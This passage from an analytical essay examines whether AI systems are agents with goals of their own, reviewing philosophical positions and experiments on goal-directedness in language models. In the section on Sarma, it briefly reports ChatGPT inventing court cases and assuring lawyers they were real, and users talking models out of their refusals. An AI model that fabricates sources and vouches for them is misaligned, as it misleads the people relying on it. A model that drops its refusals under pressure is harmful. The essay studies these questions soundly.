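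Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, sets a higher standard. A system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A program that learned chess adapts well, but only to chess. A language model can handle almost any subject, but an irrelevant detail in the prompt may change its behaviour. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, also stresses coherence. He argues that engineers who want to build agents will have to give them capacities aimed at consistency and unity of purpose, which he thinks earlier accounts of AI agency largely overlooked. Language-model agents seem to have trouble with coherence, judging by how their behaviour changed between Szeider's experiment and the island.

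### Modelling the actions not taken

Drawing on computational neuroscience, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. Such a model covers what would happen if the agent did something, including things it never does. For example, a robot that has pushed a ball out of its way would need to be able to work out where it would be now if it had tried a narrow gap instead.

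The proposal fits the experiments with rats and levers, in which an action counts as goal-directed only if the animal expects a particular result from it. It also almost reverses Butlin's verdicts. The traditional chess program models the positions that its rejected moves would lead to, so it seems to have the essential property, although it learned nothing. The Q-learning robot learned everything it does from the effects of its actions. But on a strict reading of "model" it isn't an agent, because it stores only a number for each action, and a number like 2.25 contains no information about where the ball would end up.

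The definition is deliberately inclusive, so its supporters might accept a looser reading on which the number 2.25 counts as a model, though a very poor one. The word "model" would then raise the same problem as "representation" did with the thermostat's dial. A robot might also predict the results of all its possible actions without preferring any result over another. Butlin makes this point about a hypothetical chatbot that can predict how its user will respond to each possible reply. The chatbot can take instrumental actions only if it can also evaluate those responses and use the evaluation to choose a reply.

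### Why language models might not be agents

In 2022, Butlin concluded that language models are not agents if they have only learned to predict the next word. Their outputs don't affect their inputs during training, so they can't learn to choose a word for what it makes possible later. Developers have since trained many models further on multi-step tasks, with one score for the whole attempt. This resembles Monte Carlo control, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the learner averages the total reward that followed each action, without representing why the reward came. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency. So a model that learned in this way to use tools in an environment that responds to its actions is probably an agent under Butlin's conditions.

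Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, come to the opposite conclusion by applying the three enactive conditions to ChatGPT.

The first condition is individuality. They argue that a language model is not the product of its own activity and that its activity doesn't directly affect it. It is also hard to tell what the supposed agent is. It could be the text passing through the network, the fixed set of operations applied to that text, or the hardware, which could run any other program just as well. No current model is the product of its own activity, since companies build them and keep them running. The claim that a system's activity doesn't directly affect it is weaker for an agent with files. On the island, the MIT group could remove one of the agent's abilities by deleting a note it had written.

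The second condition is normativity. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT risks nothing by failing, that its standards come from a training formula outside it, and that it notices its mistakes only when someone prompts it to check. The island agent that cancelled its own juggling record is a counterexample to the third claim. A message had told it to carry on doing whatever it wanted, but nobody had asked it to look for errors. The other two claims still hold, so the argument rests on the premise that a norm can belong to a system only if the system's existence depends on meeting it.

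The third condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be the source of what it does. A chatbot only responds to prompts, producing the most suitable continuation of each. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that when engineers add memory, planning and tools, the model's outputs shape the situation it responds to next, and it can become less reactive. They still deny that it acts, because it does not meet the other two conditions.

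Enactivists also allow that agency can have a basis other than metabolism. A person is partly a network of habits that sustain one another, and someone who sees herself as a philosopher works hard to write a good paper for reasons that have little to do with staying alive. One could look for something similar in the drawing agent on the island. Each figure it added to its list made another drawing more likely in the next session, so the pattern renewed itself. But a habit fades without practice, whereas the list would have stayed in its file even if the agent had stopped drawing for a year, so an enactivist would say that the pattern was never at risk.

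Barandiaran and Almendros suggest thinking of ChatGPT as a library that talks. Because it was trained on human writing, its outputs have the structure of purposeful activity, but there is no purpose behind them. This description fits a chatbot answering a history question better than an agent testing whether it can really juggle.

### The argument from norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no system built on optimisation can be an agent, because none can respond to norms. A norm such as "don't assert what you lack evidence for" differs from a rule such as "never print this word" because no list could cover all the situations it applies to. The argument concerns language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second network learns to score answers in line with those rankings, and the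 model is then trained to produce answers that score higher.

1. A system that responds to norms must treat some acts as impermissible, whatever it could gain from them.
2. It must be able to stop when it is about to commit such an act. The alarm that stops it can't itself work by reasoning, because the reasoning might be what has gone wrong.
3. Training from human feedback turns everything people value into a single score, so any value can give way to enough of another.
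4. A model trained in this way does nothing except maximise, so it has no such limits and no such alarm.

The first premise is true of only some norms. Most people think lying is wrong, but most would lie to save a life. If agency required having limits one would never break, it would be unclear how many people were agents.

Sarma supports the second premise with a regress: if each process of reasoning has to be checked by another, the checking never ends. Sarma's examples of alarms that avoid the regress include the pain that makes a person pull a hand off a stove and the watchdog timer that restarts a computer when its software hangs. But nerves and timers fail too. The regress shows only that checking has to stop somewhere, and that could be at a part of the system that came from optimisation.

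The third premise is right about the score but overstates its effects. In Sarma's example, accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is worth 10, and the system will give up accuracy as soon as it can get 101 points for pleasing the user. That can't happen if pleasing the user never earns more than 10. A single score can therefore protect a value completely if the designers cap the points for the other values. Sarma would answer that the system is still only calculating, but then the system's behaviour no longer supports the objection.

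The fourth premise is the weakest. Training raises a model's score, but the finished model runs whatever procedure training produced, without using the score. Ward notes that a reinforcement learner may not adopt its reward as its goal. In defending human agency, Sarma makes a similar point about evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who follow inherited and learned strategies without calculating their number of descendants. Training might likewise produce a model that does something other than maximise its score.

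Sarma also cites failures by models. In one case, ChatGPT invented court cases and assured American lawyers that they were real, and the lawyers included them in a brief. Such failures, and the ease with which users have talked models out of their refusals, are good evidence that these models had no firm limit in those situations, but they don't show that no trained model could have one. People also flatter and invent things, yet Sarma treats their lapses as failures to use an ability they have, while taking a model's lapses as proof that it lacks the ability. Sarma also holds that outside observation can reveal the absence of the alarm but never its presence, so no good behaviour by a model could count against the conclusion.

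### Whether a designed goal can be the agent's own

A robot might pass every functional test, and someone could still object that its goals are really its designer's. The argument is that the designer chose the robot's goals, or the process that produced them, and that a goal someone else chose is not one's own.

The comparison with evolution is a problem for the second step, because evolution gave people their basic motives and their goals are still their own. A critic can answer that an engineer has plans for the system, whereas evolution had no plans for anyone. But suppose two children love music because of the same genetic variant, which one has by chance and the other has because her parents selected it. Both spend their afternoons playing the piano. We might criticise the second child's parents, but it would be odd to say that only the first child really wants to play.

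Dung defends the general principle that an account of agency should not settle in advance where an agent has to come from. This is sensible for research comparing animals and machines, but it won't persuade the critic, because Dung adopts the principle partly to leave room for artificial agents, and whether there can be such agents is the point in dispute. Those who want to keep the objection therefore need another difference between human goals and designed ones, and there are three main candidates.

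One proposed condition is self-maintenance. On this view, evolution gave us hunger, but the hunger is ours because we die if we ignore it. The condition fits poorly with a hunger strike, in which a person pursues a goal that is plainly hers at the expense of her body. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that the strike maintains her identity. But if sustaining an identity is enough, a machine would not need a metabolism to have goals of its own.

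Another possible condition is the ability to revise one's goals. A smoker can decide that he no longer wants to want cigarettes, and sometimes he succeeds in changing. Ward counts this kind of reflection among the conditions for being a person and knew of no evaluations that test for it in AI systems. It separates a robot that can give up its preference for new skills from one that can only follow that preference. However, dogs and toddlers want things without being able to review their wants, so this ability can't be necessary for having goals of one's own. Revision also has to start from something the agent already cares about. The smoker gives up cigarettes because he cares about his health, which he didn't choose to care about. *Two ways of relating to (and acting for) reasons* suggests that ownership of goals may not be all or nothing, since it treats acting on reasons that agents take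 to be their own as only one way of relating to reasons.

The third candidate is the history of how the system acquired the goal. Butlin holds that learning from feedback resembles natural selection, because both preserve what has the right effects, and that learning of the right kind gives a whole system goals. On this view, a robot that discovered through its own attempts that moving the ball leads to light would have a better claim to that goal than one whose engineer programmed it in. Butlin accepts the strange consequence that an exact copy of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first, because it would never have learned anything. Manipulation is another difficulty for this condition, since a cult can use rewards to teach a recruit to want almost anything, and we may doubt that those wants are his even though he learned them himself.

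These differences don't show that a designed goal can never be the agent's own. A narrower and more convincing objection is that engineers still control the robot's goal. They can replace its reward function at any time, and the robot has no control over the change. Appetite-reducing drugs give doctors a little of this power over hunger, but no one has it over a person's goals as a whole. The objection would weaken if engineers gave up that control.

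### Six cases

None of these philosophers has discussed all six of the cases below, so most of the verdicts come from applying their stated conditions.

| | Butlin | Dung | *Agency as a functional kind* | Self-maintenance | Sarma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it learns nothing | Barely, for keeping one state steady | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | No, if its swimming is wholly inherited | Yes, on three dimensions | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
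| Soar system | No, unless it also learns from the results of its actions | Yes; its planning counts only if learned | Yes, when it simulates options it then rejects | No | Probably not, though it isn't purely an optimiser |
| Learning-progress robot | Probably not | Yes, with high autonomy and no planning | Partly | No | No |
| MAGELLAN | Yes | Yes, but with little efficacy | Doubtful | No | No |
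| Island agent | Probably | Yes, with intentionality in dispute | Probably | No | No |

There is more agreement about the thermostat than about any other example. But *Agency from a causal perspective* treats an agent's freedom as a matter of degree and says the thermostat has a little, since its only choice is how much heat to produce.

It is hard to say whether the learning-progress robot meets Butlin's conditions for agency. It acts on the world and learns from the results, but it chooses each action for the immediate learning progress it expects. The experimenters also let the toys come to rest before each new action. Both facts make the robot more like the slot-machine program than the robot that learned to move the ball. It only partly meets the counterfactual condition, because it compares the progress it would make with different actions without first predicting how each would affect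 the toys. It is doubtful whether MAGELLAN meets this condition, because although it estimates its chances of success on goals it doesn't choose, its design doesn't require it to predict what a rejected action would have led to.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Butlin and the enactivists could agree on every fact about a bacterium, including that it rebuilds itself and inherited the ability to swim towards sugar, and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Butlin sets biological accounts of agency aside at the start, which suggests that the two sides classify things for different purposes and that their disagreement is about the word "agent". The disagreement can still matter, because people attach praise, blame and legal duties to the word. But one of these can apply without the others. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*,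 separates legal from moral agency and points out that a company can own property and be sued whether or not it is a moral agent. A court could therefore decide how to treat an AI system without first choosing between Butlin and the enactivists.

Researchers could test whether a trained model only ever maximises a score by finding an act it refuses and steadily increasing what it would gain by complying. If the model eventually complied, and the point at which it did so depended on the size of the gain, then a large enough gain could outweigh whatever made it refuse. Sarma's fourth premise would be false for that model if it kept refusing however large the gain, and researchers could trace the refusal to a part of the network that blocks the act regardless of the gain.

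Researchers could also test whether Butlin's historical condition makes a difference to behaviour. They would train one network by reinforcement and a second to copy it, then put both in situations new to them. If the original were better at finding new ways to achieve the same goals, its training history would have given it an ability that the copy lacked. If they did equally well, calling only one of them an agent would be a choice about how to use the word.

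Experiments are less likely to refute enactivists if they claim only that nothing matters to a system that can't perish. Some could claim more boldly that such a system will never keep up a purpose for long without people to restart it. The island agents that ran for hours without a reset fit this prediction, because they ended up in idle loops. The bolder claim would be false if an agent that can't perish pursued one difficult project for a year, corrected its own mistakes and needed no reminders.

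## How to test whether a system has goals and where they came from

An agent that worked on one project for a year would look as if it had a goal, but many things without goals can look that way too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any designed plug would, but it isn't trying to. The robot in the room might likewise follow a fixed routine at dusk, driving two metres, turning left and lowering its gripper. This turns the lamp on every evening, but the robot would make the same movements if someone had taken the lamp away.

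A system's statements about its goals can also mislead. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build two towers of equal height from blocks it could measure only roughly. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

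Philosophers disagree about what would settle whether a system has a goal. Ward explains that in some theories the answer depends on how the system is disposed to act, and in others on what it represents internally. Researchers have tests for both. To test dispositions, they have to change something and see how the system responds, because its ordinary behaviour fits too many explanations.

### Making the outcome worthless

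The test with the rats and the food pellets is called outcome devaluation. To use it on the robot, a researcher needs a second action for comparison, because a robot that presses the lamp switch less might have slowed down overall.

1. The robot learns that a switch lights the lamp and a button rings a bell. It comes to press each about 20 times an hour.
2. In another room, the researcher fits it with a camera that bright light blinds, and shines a torch at it so that it experiences the effect.
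3. The researcher disconnects both the lamp and the bell, returns the robot to the room and counts its presses.

The researcher must disconnect the lamp, because if each press still dazzled the robot, it could learn to stop pressing from the unpleasant results, without anticipating anything. The counts below illustrate what they might find.

| Switch presses per hour | Button presses per hour | Interpretation |
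|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | The robot pressed the switch because it wanted the light |
| 20 | 19 | Pressing the switch had become a habit |
| 4 | 5 | The robot has slowed down generally, so the test is inconclusive |

A simple Q-learning robot would produce the result in the second row, because what happened in the other room doesn't change the number it stores for pressing the switch. A robot that predicts the light and then evaluates that prediction would produce the result in the first row, even if the two robots had behaved identically until then.

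Devaluation is harder to arrange for a language model. If the researcher writes in the prompt that light is now worthless, the model may treat this as an instruction to leave the switch alone, and its compliance would reveal little about its earlier goals. It would be better to let the model discover the change for itself.

An experiment by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, resembles devaluation in some respects. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to move one step at a time through a grid, described in text, to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key.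 In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up this key in 67% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to the key would do so in about half.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt. The agents that hoarded keys in the chest game made a similar mistake. The researchers did not control how the model had learned about keys, so they can't tell a habit from a weak preference for collecting things. In the grids without a door, the model ignored the key 83% of the time, which suggests that its behaviour mostly depended on what the key was for.

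### Blocking the path

A researcher can also keep the outcome the same and change the ways to reach it. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a preference among kinds of experience. By this definition, someone who only wants to get to the park should be indifferent between routes that lead there, while someone who also wants coffee will prefer routes that pass a café. If we see a person take the café route every day, we can't tell which goal she has until the café or the street closes and we see which route she takes then.

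To test the robot, the researcher might put the ball in front of the switch or move the switch to another wall. Either change would make the fixed routine fail. Arghal and colleagues similarly mirrored, rotated and transposed their grids and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so a memorised route or a preference for moving right can't explain its success.

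Everitt and colleagues tested persistence by asking models to build a tower from 15 blocks and making it collapse when it reached a preset height. The models could then rebuild it or give up. But a system can also persist without representing a goal, as a thermostat does, or a robot that only follows a beacon. In another of their tests, some of the weaker models measured the same block again and again because they got stuck repeating their own output.

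### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe fails this test because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, and it ends up where it intended 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

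0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Going left becomes the better choice, with a probability of 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese should switch once it has had enough trials to learn about the new ice, whereas one that turns right out of habit will not.

Another change to the experiment can show whether the mouse wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experimenter starts giving the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it still adjusts to reach the right-hand square, it wanted to be there for some other reason. Similarly, a researcher could cut the lamp's wire, let the robot learn of this, and see whether it still goes to any trouble to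 press the switch.

The test can also show whether a system influences people on purpose. Suppose a company trains a program to recommend articles that a model of its users predicts they will click on. If the company built that model from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations, different reactions would have led to different recommendations. By this test, the program then influences its users' opinions on purpose rather than as a side effect.

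A thermostat fails the test of adapting to a change in what its actions do, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had converted to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They think most trained networks generally aren't agents, because they can't adapt to such a change once training stops, but that the training process is. Butlin would still count the trained network as an agent.

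Language-model agents complicate this verdict. Their networks are also fixed after training, but an agent may well press the other control if it reads that someone has swapped the wires of the lamp and the bell. In this respect it resembles a person, who can also adjust after being told about a change.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

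To calculate it, a researcher supposes that the system is trying to maximise some utility U, which gives each result a number. Real agents make mistakes, so the researcher considers every level of competence. At each level, the prediction is the most random behaviour that would achieve that much utility, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action a is

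p(a) = e^(β × U(a)) / Σ e^(β × U),

where the sum covers all the available actions and β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and a larger β makes the better action more likely. The score is

average of log p(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions),

with β set to whatever value predicts the behaviour best. It measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than random guessing does.

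Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes to it 80% of the time, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it misses. The best β is 0.69, which makes the predicted probability of going to the cheese exactly 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two actions gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident. A researcher could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

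MacDermott and colleagues tested a simulated agent that had to reach a corner of a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the agent's score for the true goal fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. They also had a program search for the utility that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and the score for that utility stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so its goal appeared to be only those squares. An efficient agent can therefore seem to have a narrower goal than it has.

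The measure can't always separate ends from means either. If the switch is the only link between the robot's actions and the light, the robot scores at least as high for wanting the switch pressed as for wanting the lamp lit. The measure doesn't identify habits either, because a robot that presses the switch automatically is very predictable on the assumption that it wants light. It also uses only behaviour in the conditions the researcher observed. On the CoinRun training levels, for example, assuming that the agent wanted the coin would have predicted its moves about as well as assuming that it wanted to reach the right-hand end.

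### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A poor result may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of commitment to the goal. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance its abilities allow − random performance).

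If random towers average 15 cm and a model's abilities should let it build towers of 17 cm, a model whose towers average 16.5 cm scores 0.75. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on four tasks with three to five simulated blocks.

- In Information Gathering, the model built the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%.
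- In Cognitive Effort, it received the exact heights and worked out how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the towers. One action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.
- The Combined task added the noisy measurements to this.

To estimate how well a model could perform given its abilities, the researchers tested each ability separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

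Most models performed below their abilities on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about a model.

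The researchers also varied the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even the encouraged model performed well below what its abilities allowed.

These results are evidence that a model can have an ability and not use it to pursue the goal it was given. They don't show that the models lack goals. Developers may have trained them to keep answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the goal in the prompt. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

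### Looking inside the network

If a goal is a represented future state, researchers might find it among a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Arghal and colleagues looked for one in GPT-OSS-20B using probes, small networks trained to read information from a larger network's activations. The team recorded the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning and just after it finished.

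A probe identified the contents of about 70% of the grid's squares from the earlier activations, and up to 76% on grids of one size. Its best guess of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39% of squares on the grids where the first probe identified 76%, so the model did not store the map in an easily readable form.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the map they had decoded. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been correct on the decoded map. They conclude that many mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but one or two of the four moves lead towards the goal on almost any map, so some of the matches must be coincidence. The model's moves also usually fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

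Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right in 42% of cases before the reasoning and 66% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The map became harder to read after the reasoning. The model seems to have a rough map and a vague plan before it reasons, and little more than its next move afterwards.

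A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the model used what the probes had found, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the model's choice of move. The choice changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing that much is not very different from showing the model another grid. Even if the model did use a map of the grid, that would not show that it had the goal of reaching the goal square, since an agent with the goal of avoiding that square would also need to know where it was.

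There is stronger evidence for a much smaller kind of goal. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. The model often selected the last word of the second line before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of that word or replaced it with another, the model often wrote a different line that led to a new ending. The planned ending therefore influenced the words before it, although this goal lasted for only one line. A comparable result for the robot would be that it turned round when researchers changed the internal state marking its target from the lamp to the bell.

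### How the answer depends on the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on prior choices that the system itself doesn't determine. An observer who applies the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues has to decide where the system ends, which causes to include, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Abel and colleagues call this set of decisions a reference frame.

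Without some restriction on what counts as a goal, everything has one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock.

The argument applies to every test above. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model includes. They describe a learning program with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their reward. A detailed model of this program contains two agents with different aims, while a coarser one contains a single agent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets the maximum score if we take its goal to be producing exactly the actions it produces. The choice of frame also affects whether a language model passes the causal test. If the language model reads about the swapped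 wires and presses the other control, one observer may conclude that its policy has changed, and another that the same policy has received a different input.

Answers that depend on a frame of reference aren't necessarily arbitrary. Speed depends on one too, but once two people agree on a frame, they can measure a car's speed and find that one of them was wrong. Some frames also predict behaviour much better than others, and Abel and colleagues leave open whether this could be a principle for choosing between them. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and it is weakest on boundaries. One of their examples is a person holding a stick, which we might or might not count as part of the person. But Barandiaran and colleagues chose the living cell because it produces its own boundary, and the stick example doesn't address that kind of case.

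Researchers should state their frame, meaning how they describe the outcome and what they count as part of the system, and repeat the test in other frames. If the robot stops pressing the switch after devaluation, they should check whether the result still holds when the outcome is described as "brightness reading above 50" instead of "lamp lit", or when the system includes its memory files. If the robot looks goal-directed under only one peculiar description, that appearance is probably due mostly to the description.

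### Finding where a goal came from

Passing these tests doesn't show where a system's goal came from, because they examine only the current system, and different histories can produce the same system. Two robots could pass every test with the goal of lighting the lamp, even if an engineer wrote the goal into one and the other adopted it after weeks of exploring. Including the training process, as Kenton and colleagues do, is a step towards finding the origin because it shows how different training would have changed the system.

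An experiment to find out where a system's goals came from would have to vary each possible source separately. Suppose the robot runs on a small language model that researchers can train themselves.

1. They prepare three training histories. All three models learn from the same text. One then practises lighting lamps for reward, one practises other tasks, and one has no further training.
2. They write three prompts. One only explains the controls, one adds that the robot is curious, and one mentions that people like a well-lit room.
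3. They supply three goal spaces. The robot can choose its goals from a list of ball positions, from a list that also includes the lamp, or by writing any sentence it likes.
4. They run all 27 combinations ten times each, and save a copy of the robot, including its files, every hour. They also save copies of each model during training.
5. They give the saved copies the devaluation and changed-means tests. The original never takes them, because a test is also an experience and might give it the goal.

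The goal first appears at the earliest point from which the copies consistently pass both kinds of test. Researchers should list in advance the goals they will test for, because if they try enough descriptions, one will eventually fit by chance.

| When the goal appears | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| In copies saved before the robot enters the room, but only after practice with lamps | Reward during training |
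| In the first hour, but only with the prompt about well-lit rooms | The prompt |
| With most histories and prompts, but only if the list includes the lamp | The supplied goal space |
| At very different times in different runs of the same combination | Events in the room |

The island experiment varied the prompt and the model, but each model had its own unknown training history. The MIT group did not test when a goal began to guide behaviour.

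A goal can also depend on several sources together. If it appears only when the robot has practised with lamps and the prompt mentions light, it makes no sense to ask what percentage came from each. Testing every combination would show that both were necessary. To isolate the influence of the training text, which all three models share, the researchers would also have to train models on different text.

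Researchers can also rerun the saved copies to narrow down when the cause of a goal arose. Suppose a robot adopts the goal of lighting the lamp in its 40th hour. The researchers can run the copy from the 39th hour ten more times in the same room, with small differences in where the ball starts. If nine of the ten soon adopt the goal too, the robot was already close to having it, and the researchers should look further back. If only one does, they should find out what happened in the original robot's 40th hour. For example, the ball may have rolled against the switch.
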